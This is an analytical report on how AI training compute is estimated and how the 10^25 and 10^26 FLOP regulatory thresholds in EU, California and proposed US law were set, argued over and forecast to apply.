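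Epoch also used test scores to find candidates for its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Staff reviewed recent releases from companies with enough chips for such a run, the most downloaded large models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and benchmark leaderboards. On the leaderboards, they looked for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to have passed 10^25 FLOP. For Chinese developers, they used a lower cutoff, based on the scores of models known to be just under that figure.

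To check the method, Epoch applied it to models whose compute it knew, fitting the curves each time without the model being tested. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range for the error ran from 1.1 to 5. Of the seven individual results that Epoch lists, five were too high. Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. In another test, the method estimated 2 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24. An official who relied on these estimates would have put both models above the EU's threshold when both were below it.

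Seven results are too few to prove that the method usually overestimates compute, but there is good reason to expect overestimates for newer models. If a developer finds a more efficient way to train, its model needs less compute to reach a given score than the older models on the curve did, so the estimate is too high. The largest error of the seven was for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP against an estimate of 4.6 × 10^24. Epoch tries to limit the problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It gave no estimate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others and had probably benefited from better techniques. It also does not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on how much computation they use to answer each question.

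When an analyst infers a model's compute from its capability, the estimate can't also be evidence that compute is a good proxy for capability. Epoch AI advises researchers to leave such estimates out of studies of how compute relates to benchmark scores.

Image and video models lack standard benchmarks, so Epoch's judgements about them are even rougher. Epoch included OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 because people preferred their videos to those from Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because both companies had enough chips for a larger training run.

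### How far an estimate can be from the truth

Epoch gives each entry in its database one of three confidence grades. Each grade corresponds to a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Grade | 90% range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | The developer reported the figure, or an analyst had to assume only the utilisation |
| Likely | A factor of 10 either way | Some important detail, such as the number format, is ambiguous |
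| Speculative | A factor of 31 either way | The training time and hardware are themselves guesses |

The grade describes the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameters and training data size), so a model with a reliable compute estimate can still have a poor grade. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the estimate had to be based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. The estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a factor of 31 either way gives a range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes both the European and the American threshold.

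These ranges can be used to calculate the chance that a model is on the wrong side of a threshold. The calculation assumes that errors are log-normal, so the true value is as likely to be double the estimate as half of it. In a normal distribution, 90% of cases lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. For a Confident estimate, one standard deviation on a natural logarithmic scale is therefore ln(3) / 1.645, or 0.668.

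If the estimate is 8 × 10^25, the true value would have to be at least 1.25 times as large to reach 10^26. The natural logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223, which is 0.334 standard deviations above the middle. A law firm or journalist who relied on the estimate to report that the model was exempt in California would therefore have a 37% chance of being wrong, even though the estimate had Epoch's best grade.

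The same calculation for other estimates gives these chances that the true figure is above 10^26 FLOP:

| Estimate (FLOP) | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 8 × 10^25 | 37% | 44% | 46% |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 73% | 61% | 58% |
| 3 × 10^26 | 95% | 78% | 70% |

As the uncertainty in an estimate grows, the probability that the model exceeds the threshold approaches 50%, whatever the estimate. To be 95% sure that a model is below 10^26 FLOP, an analyst needs an estimate under 3.3 × 10^25 if Epoch grades it Confident, or under 3.2 × 10^24 if Epoch grades it Speculative. Epoch gives the Confident grade both to exact totals published by developers and to figures it had to calculate, so the grade overstates the uncertainty of the published totals.

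### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of the compute used to train a leading developer's models. They got a partial check on December 4, 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The disclosure appeared in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which is mostly about pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for limits on AI development.

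According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people had often overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models and that many of the models had used far less than 10^26 operations. He added that this mattered for regulation. Anthropic had by then been arguing for half a year that the threshold for large developers should fall to 10^25.

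Kaplan attributes recent growth in capability more to better algorithms than to extra compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP for any single training run, even without limiting the pace of its research. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for that research, because running experiments and producing training data use a great deal of it.

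Anthropic did not publish a total for any individual model or say which models were the exceptions to "most", so the statement doesn't establish the legal status of any particular Claude model. It doesn't establish Anthropic's own status either, because a single training run above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer in California, even if it never releases the model.

Outside analysts began discussing the statement within hours. In the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. This rules out the simplest way the totals could be misleadingly low. Vladimir Nesov, a forum member who publishes estimates of this kind, replied that "most" still allows Anthropic's largest models, sold as Mythos and Fable, to have used more than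 10^26. Nesov thought the statement probably did mean that some models in the smaller Opus line used less than that.

Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and his revision shows how sensitive such estimates are to their assumptions. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10^26 by the rule of thumb. After the disclosure, he thought 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter might be closer, which gives 7.3 × 10^25. Neither change is dramatic, and both sets of assumptions were plausible to someone who follows the subject closely, but the estimate fell by a factor of four, to below the American threshold. He also had to change his assumptions about the number format and about how efficiently the chips run when serving customers, because he had worked out the model's size partly from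 Anthropic's prices.

Epoch's published estimates for Claude are harder to judge, because its list of models above 10^25 FLOP has no Claude model from 2026.

| Model | Released | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's remarks about cost |
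| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative, by comparison with earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative, by comparison with earlier models |

Four of the five are below 10^26 anyway. In early 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Willison (2025) reproduces the message. Epoch's range for the model, 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

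Claude Opus 4 is the doubtful case. Epoch reasoned that it was larger than the Sonnet models and might be comparable with the biggest models from other companies, and wrote that its training had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^26, which suggests the model is about as likely to be below the threshold as above it, but the figure in the table puts it above.

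At the usual growth rate of 4.4 times a year, a starting point of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would imply about 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP for a comparable model from 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year used less than a sixth of that. Anthropic had encouraged such forecasts by telling Mollick that future models would be much bigger. Some of them may well have been, but the disclosure suggests that Claude models did not usually improve through bigger training runs.

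### Errors that all point the same way

The error in a count of models above a threshold depends on whether the errors in the individual estimates are independent, so the chance of misclassifying one model is a poor guide to it. Suppose an analyst has Confident estimates for ten models: three at 3 × 10^26, three at 1.5 × 10^26, two at 8 × 10^25 and two at 5 × 10^25. Six of the ten estimates are above 10^26. If the errors are independent, some models estimated to be above the threshold are really below it, and some estimated to be below are really above. Adding up the chances from the table gives an expected count of 6.1, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The analyst's count is therefore probably about right, even though some of the models may be misclassified.

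All ten estimates could also be twice as high as they should be, perhaps because the analyst assumed an outdated level of efficiency. The models estimated at 8 × 10^25 would then be centred on 4 × 10^25, and the chance that each exceeds 10^26 would drop from 37% to 9%. For the models at 1.5 × 10^26, it would drop from 73% to 33%. The expected number of models above 10^26 would fall from 6.1 to 3.4. Adding more models would not help, because an error shared by every estimate doesn't average out.

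Anthropic has said that outside estimates were typically too high, which points to a systematic error. The causes it gives, particularly faster algorithmic progress, probably apply to other developers too. But the disclosure covers only one company, and no average overestimate has been published, so halving every figure in the database would still be a guess. It makes more sense to count models using both the original and the halved figures, and check whether a proposed threshold still works as intended.

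Counting only models with published totals avoids the problem, but it would leave out most of the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Companies that keep their models closed publish sizes and token counts far less often than developers of open models do.

### What counts towards the total

Even a developer with perfect records has to decide which computation to count. This choice hardly mattered when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training, the initial training run, then accounted for 90% to 99% of the total, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an Epoch AI article written with policy staff from Google DeepMind. Developers now use much more compute in later stages. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. The article estimated in 2025 that compute for this kind of training was growing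 tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

The laws agree on pre-training and differ on some of the rest. Epoch's database follows its own rules.

| Computation | EU | California and New York | South Korea's draft notice | Epoch's compute field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Included | Included | Included, unless it did not substantially contribute to performance | Unclear |
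| Generating synthetic data | Included | Not mentioned | Probably included, as data preparation | Left out |

Epoch AI describes its treatment of fine-tuning inconsistently. According to its documentation, it records fine-tuning compute in a separate column from the main figure, and it counts training as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that or if it plainly starts from a finished model. But in the article on compute policies, Epoch states that its estimates add pre-training and post-training together. Perhaps staff add the later stages when a developer presents them as part of one process and record them separately otherwise. A database user who wants a total in California's sense would need to check the fine-tuning column and add that compute if the main figure doesn't already include it.

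Synthetic data is text that one model produces for training another. Generating it can take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, it took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 10^25 to generate synthetic data. A database entry for pre-training alone would show 7 × 10^25. California's total would be 9.5 × 10^25 if the state does not count synthetic data, which would put the model below the state's threshold. Korea's total could include synthetic data and reach 1.05 × 10^26, which would meet that country's compute condition.

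Compute totals usually leave out some of the compute used to develop a model. When a developer distils a large model into a small one, rules typically count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the compute. Reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, also take substantial compute to train and run. Epoch AI found that regulatory totals leave this compute out.

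Similar doubts apply when a developer continues training an existing model. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI both do this between releases. If a model takes 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its successor starts from the finished model and adds 5 × 10^25, neither run exceeds 10^26, but the successor's cumulative total under California's definition is 1.2 × 10^26. Anthropic has not said whether its figures for 2026 include the compute used to train earlier models. Including it could put a model with a long line of predecessors over the threshold.

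When a different company does the additional training, the laws differ even more. In BSA's example, a customer adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that took 9 × 10^25, and the Korean draft would place every duty on the customer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The customer in BSA's example uses 22%, so the original developer would remain the provider in Europe. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, though the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means.

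## Placing the line

An official who has a list of models and a compute figure for each still has to choose a threshold. The two main thresholds date from late 2023, when the United States settled on 10^26 operations at the end of October and the European Union settled on 10^25 in early December. Neither published a calculation to support its choice, and many of the explanations now given came later.

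### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

In Executive Order 14110, President Biden instructed the Department of Commerce to define which models developers had to report, and to keep that definition up to date. The order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations until the department did so, without giving a reason for the figure. That threshold was still in force when President Trump revoked the order. By then, a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, had used the same figure. California's SB 53 repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", so the legislators probably copied the number.

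The EU documented its reasoning better. The preamble to the AI Act describes the compute threshold as an initial one that should change with the technology. In a December 2023 Q&A, the European Commission explained that 10^25 FLOP captured the most advanced models of the time, namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It added that models above that threshold could pose systemic risks and that nobody yet understood their capabilities well enough. This explanation suggests that the Commission had particular models in mind and a threshold low enough to include them.

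The usual explanation for the 10^26 threshold, inferred after the fact, is that American officials wanted to exempt every existing model and cover the next generation. This is consistent with Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which is about a fifth of the threshold, but that estimate is speculative and OpenAI had not published the model's total training compute.

The table shows some well-known models that were above or below each threshold when governments or legislatures adopted it. Most of the figures are Epoch's, and the rest come from the rule of thumb. Many were estimated later, so they can't show what officials knew at the time.

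| Line and date | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26, US executive order, October 2023 | None known | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), Falcon-180B (3.8 × 10^24), Llama 2-70B (8 × 10^23) |
| 10^25, political agreement on the EU AI Act, December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5 × 10^25), GPT-4; Inflection-2 almost exactly on the line | Falcon-180B, Llama 2-70B |
| 10^26, SB 1047 passes the legislature, August 2024 | None known | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25) |
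| 10^26, SB 53 becomes law, September 2025 | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26), perhaps Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) | Claude Sonnet 4 (5 × 10^25), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10^25), DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) |

In 2023 and 2024, a rule with a threshold of 10^26 therefore applied only to models that did not yet exist. By September 2025, the same threshold covered some of the leading models but not others.

Some of the people who worked on SB 53 seem not to have noticed that some of their own examples of frontier models fall below the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the bill's September hearing, lists OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as modern frontier models. At least two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, fall short of the threshold, and R1 used only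 about a twenty-fifth of the required compute. The state's expert group included Alibaba's QwQ-32B in a similar list in its June report. A model with 32 billion parameters would need more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, over 30 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B.

### What a crude number can do

AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A regulator cannot examine every model closely, so it needs an easy, early test to pick out the few that deserve a closer look, and training compute can serve as one. Heim and Koessler thought the safety measures a developer must take should depend on that closer look, not on compute alone.

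Where to set a threshold depends on what happens to the models above it. Suppose that 60 models exceed 10^25 FLOP and ten of those exceed 10^26. Six of the 60 are dangerous: five of the ten largest, and one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If a regulator tests every model above 10^25, it runs 60 tests and, if the tests work, imposes heavy duties on only the six dangerous models. If it skips the tests and imposes the duties on every model above 10^25, they also fall on 54 harmless models. Raising the threshold to 10^26, still without tests, reduces the number of harmless models covered to five but misses the dangerous model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

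This is a reason to set a filter lower than a strict boundary, and the main thresholds follow that pattern, since the EU's contestable line is lower than California's strict one. The difference seems unplanned, though, because California's figure of 10^26 began as a trigger for reporting, a light duty that would have justified a lower number.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, argued that policymakers had given no scientific justification for either threshold, and that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training regularly allow smaller models to outperform larger ones from a year or two before. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more compute for each answer, and training compute captures little of this. Hooker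 concluded that the thresholds as written would probably fail to reduce risk. If governments kept using compute, she wanted thresholds that adjust over time, together with other measures of risk.

Treating the threshold as a first filter partly answers this. A crude test does little harm if a better one follows it and someone can still catch the models it misses. But Heim and Koessler's reasoning doesn't justify a particular number, since it would support 3 × 10^25 as well as 10^25 or 10^26. It also gives little support to a law that has no second test.

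Another possible reply is that the evidence Hooker wanted may arrive too late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, in which a government that acts on limited evidence may impose useless rules, while one that waits may leave society unprepared. This is a fair argument for choosing a number before the evidence is complete, and for treating it as provisional, as both the US federal government and the EU did at first.

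### What California's experts advised

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, warning in his veto message that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorts the possible thresholds into four kinds.

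| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | When a developer knows the result | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its staff or revenue | US employers with ten or fewer workers are exempt from some injury records | Before training | Small companies can build powerful models |
| The cost of the model, including compute | US air pollution permits for plants emitting more than 100 or 250 tons a year | Before training | Weak guide to risk, and quickly out of date |
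| The model's own properties, such as test results | A limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training | Little agreement on which tests to trust |
| The model's impact, such as its users | Stricter EU rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release | Developers of open models may not know who uses them |

Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting from the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can set the threshold by revenue, and one that worries about cyberattacks can use tests of hacking ability. They then checked whether each measure was practical, including whether outsiders can verify it. When companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't, and the group cited earlier AI rules in New York as an example.

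The group advised against using compute alone. It raised objections like Hooker's and added that image, video and text models need very different amounts of compute, and that distillation and synthetic data make the total hard to define. It suggested that compute, if legislators used it at all, might work best as an initial filter. The group received more than 60 responses to its draft report. Respondents who addressed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all accepted that the thresholds have significant flaws.

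SB 53 follows this advice only in part. The law combines compute with revenue, but its definitions include no test of a model's capabilities, and the experts had cautioned against general company measures such as revenue. They worried that such measures would cover huge companies that are only experimenting with AI, which the compute condition prevents. They also worried that small companies with powerful models would not be covered, and in California those companies do avoid the heavier duties.

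### Adding money to the test

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. That cost would have been calculated using average cloud computing prices at the start of training.

At first the cost condition would have made little difference. At the price Epoch estimates for Llama 2-70B, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so a model over the compute threshold would usually have been over the cost threshold too. The cost condition would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. If prices fell by 30% a year, 10^26 operations would cost $96 million after one year and $47 million after three. By then $100 million would buy 2.1 × 10^26 operations, which would be the effective compute threshold. That threshold would thus have risen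 as hardware improved, although cheaper hardware does not make a model safer.

SB 53 replaced the model's cost with the company's revenue as a criterion for coverage. According to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the bill as it stood in July 2025 applied to any developer that had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The committee proposed adding a minimum annual revenue of $100 million to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. The committee's second analysis says that legislators raised the figure to $500 million in September to address the concerns of the bill's opponents, who included several technology trade groups. In its discussion of scope, the committee explained the revenue tiers but took the 10^26 threshold as given.

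The September amendments added duties for some developers and reduced them for others. For example, a start-up with $60 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had no duties under the July amendments, because it was too small to be a "large developer". Under the final text, it would have to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents. A company with a similar model and $300 million in revenue would go from the full set of duties to the basic ones. The change to the revenue threshold would not affect a company with $2 billion in revenue.

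Another September amendment probably mattered more to the largest companies. The July version required a large developer to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model it released, whatever its size. The developer could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk from its safety protocol, but it had to explain how it did so. In the final version, these duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that releases three models, trained with 3 × 10^26, 6 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations, would have had to publish three reports under the July text and now has to publish one. This change alone exempts most of Anthropic's 2026 models from the reporting rule, since they used less than 10^26 FLOP, even if the company has trained a larger model that makes it a frontier developer.

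Legislators took away the Attorney General's power to update the definition by regulation. The California Department of Technology can only advise, so the 10^26 threshold stays in place until the legislature votes to change it.

### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. Its duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic bases these figures on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", but does not show how it arrived at them. It expects that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability-based threshold may make sense later.

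Politico published a draft federal bill by Anthropic on October 16. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, wrote that it translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (post reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. They complained mostly about unlicensed evaluators and the difficulty of blocking a dangerous model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety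 bill after a safety backlash*).

According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, arguing that the rules would burden smaller firms and independent developers most, while well-funded laboratories could absorb the expense. The article puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

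If compute were the only test, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would soon cover many companies. At the Llama 2-70B price, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. But the financial test in Anthropic's framework would exempt nearly all of them. A company with $40 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would have no duties under it, however large its model. Sacks's prediction would come true only if a bill dropped that test or a great many companies grew past it. The test counts "AI-derived" revenue, which is a loose term. An ordinary software company with $600 million in sales might find that most of its revenue counts once every product has AI features. If it also trained its own model with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, it would have the same duties as Google.

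The hundredfold gap also does not apply to every leading model. A figure of 10^27 FLOP may describe the largest training runs, but Anthropic says some of its record-setting models used less than 10^26, which is less than ten times the proposed line of 10^25. This is the best argument for 10^25, because a line at 10^26 would miss those models. Anthropic has a stake in the outcome. Its proposal would bring more of its own models under the rules, but it could also impose costs on competitors that are less able to pay them.

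The main bill before Congress, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the higher number. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who introduced it on July 23. The bill defines a frontier model much as California does, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later modifications. The text on Trahan's website prints the figure as "10✖26", but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that they mean 10^26. The act would also stop states from imposing their own duties of this kind, so its definition would largely displace those of California, New York and Illinois.

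Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, said it focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill singles them out mostly through financial tests, in two tiers above the basic one. Its tests differ considerably from those in the other proposals.

| Rule | Training compute | Money test |
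|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| SB 53, in force | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, for the heavier duties |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion |
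| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion |

A laboratory could sell nothing, spend $2 billion of investors' money a year for three years, and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, it would have only the basic duties, because both make further duties depend on revenue. Anthropic's framework would apply to it in full, since spending alone is enough to qualify. If the purpose is to cover dangerous models, the framework handles this case better, because a lack of customers doesn't make a model safer.

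The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The official in charge would have to set the threshold at the level that best captures the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The official could therefore find that 10^26 had become too high but be unable to reduce it.

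### The top tenth of which list?

Both sides of this dispute say they want rules for the top of the field. A legislature could write that aim into law directly by covering the top 10% of models by training compute, but it would have to choose which list of models to use.

Epoch's counts from mid-2025 show how much the choice of list matters. Of the 324 models that Epoch placed above 10^23 FLOP, 33 had probably reached 10^25, so the EU's threshold covered about the top tenth of this list. But only 156 of the 324 were notable. If about 90% of the 33 largest were notable, as among the frontier models in Malik's files, then the threshold covered about 30 of the 156, or 19%. An official who wanted to cover the top tenth of the notable list would find that 10^25 caught nearly twice as many models as intended, and would raise the threshold until it covered only 16. It's impossible to say exactly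 where the new threshold would fall, because eight of the 33 entries have no compute figure.

A made-up list with complete figures shows the size of the effect. It has 40 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which 20 are notable. The nine largest are all notable and used 4 × 10^26, 2 × 10^26, 9 × 10^25, 5 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25, 2 × 10^25, 1.2 × 10^25, 8 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

| List | Models | Top 10% | Where the line can fall (FLOP) |
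|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 20 | 2 | Between 9 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 |
| Notable models, if the developer of the second-largest discloses nothing | 19 | 2 | Between 5 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 |
| All models above 10^23 | 40 | 4 | Between 3 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus 40 models between 10^22 and 10^23 | 80 | 8 | Between 6 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 |

An official using the notable list could round the threshold to 10^26, while one using the fuller list would set it at about 4 × 10^25 and cover twice as many models. Leaving out a model whose training compute is undisclosed lowers the threshold, because a smaller model takes its place in the top tenth. Adding 40 small models that no one wants to regulate also lowers it, by a factor of about six, even though the largest models are the same.

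A rule that covered a set number of models, such as the ten largest, would avoid this last problem. But a missing large model would still distort which models the rule covered, and a developer would need to know its competitors' totals to find out whether the rule applied to its own model.

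## Counting the models a line will catch

A threshold that covers three models today could cover hundreds in five years, because developers keep building larger models while the number in the statute stays the same. For example, Epoch AI knew of 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. An official who has to staff a regulator therefore needs to forecast how many models the threshold will cover, as well as count the ones it covers now.

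Two forecasts came out in the spring of 2025. Epoch started from the largest single training run and worked down to the smaller ones. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning started from the computing power of the whole AI industry and divided it among models.

### Working down from the largest run

Epoch AI first projects the largest training run of each future year from the cost of the computing cluster, the operations per second that each dollar of hardware provides, and the length of the run. The largest cluster at the start of 2025 cost about $3 billion, enough for about 83,000 chips at $36,000 each, including servers and networking. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second for 100 days, the run uses 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This is close to Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, which in February 2025 became the first model in Epoch's data above 10^26.

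Spending on the largest training run has grown about threefold a year. Epoch expects operations per dollar to grow by 30% a year and the length of the run by about 13%. Together, these would multiply training compute by about 4.4 a year, close to the 4.6 in Epoch's median scenario. That scenario has a $200 billion cluster in 2030, which is below the level that five full years of tripling would reach. Epoch lowered the figure from about $300 billion because training all the models in the forecast would have needed too much electricity.

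Epoch next estimates how the other models' compute is distributed below that of the largest one. It expresses the compute of each notable model from 2010 to 2024 relative to the largest run of its time, and assumes that future models will be spread out in much the same way. It adjusts the top of this distribution to match its forecast of how many models will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then projects how many notable models will appear each year, draws that many from the distribution at random, and counts those above the threshold.

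Suppose developers release 100 notable models a year. Eight use more than a tenth of the largest training run's compute, 20 use between a hundredth and a tenth, and 25 use between a thousandth and a hundredth. When the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP catches eight of that year's models. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, it reaches 10^28 FLOP about a year and a half later, and the same threshold catches 28 models a year. After another year and a half, it catches 53.

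Epoch ran the calculation for three scenarios. The outer two are plausible extremes, and Epoch does not attach probabilities to them.

| Input or result | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models using more than a tenth of the largest run's compute in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
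| All models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building and then stop increasing their spending. The aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts of power for training in 2030, compared with the roughly 11 gigawatts that the world's AI data centres used for all purposes in 2024. Epoch calls that plausible but unlikely, so 528 is better treated as an upper limit than as a number to plan for.

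Raising the threshold tenfold would keep the count low only briefly. In the median scenario, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after those above 10^26 and number more than 100 by 2030.

### Dividing up the industry's compute

Kumar and Manning's forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, starts with all the compute that companies use for AI, including running finished models for customers. To estimate how fast this total grows, they combined two figures. The researcher Romeo Dean had forecast growth of 3.4 times a year, and the training compute of notable models had grown 6.3 times a year between 2017 and 2023. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which produces growth of about 4.1 times a year. They admit that the weighting is subjective.

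They assume that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They again use the historical pattern to divide it among models of different sizes. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest have used about 90% of training compute, and models in the next tenfold range down have used about 9%. A program draws models at random from each range until it has used up that range's compute. It repeats the process 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

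One of these inputs is the largest model's share of the year's training compute, which Kumar and Manning vary between 5% and 50%. If a year's training runs total 10^27 FLOP and the largest takes 5%, it uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A typical model in the top range then uses about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the 9 × 10^26 FLOP available to that range is enough to train about 57 of them. If the largest model takes 50%, models in the top range are ten times bigger, and the same compute is enough for only about six. A market with one dominant developer therefore produces far fewer large models than one with many equal rivals, even if both use the same amount of compute.

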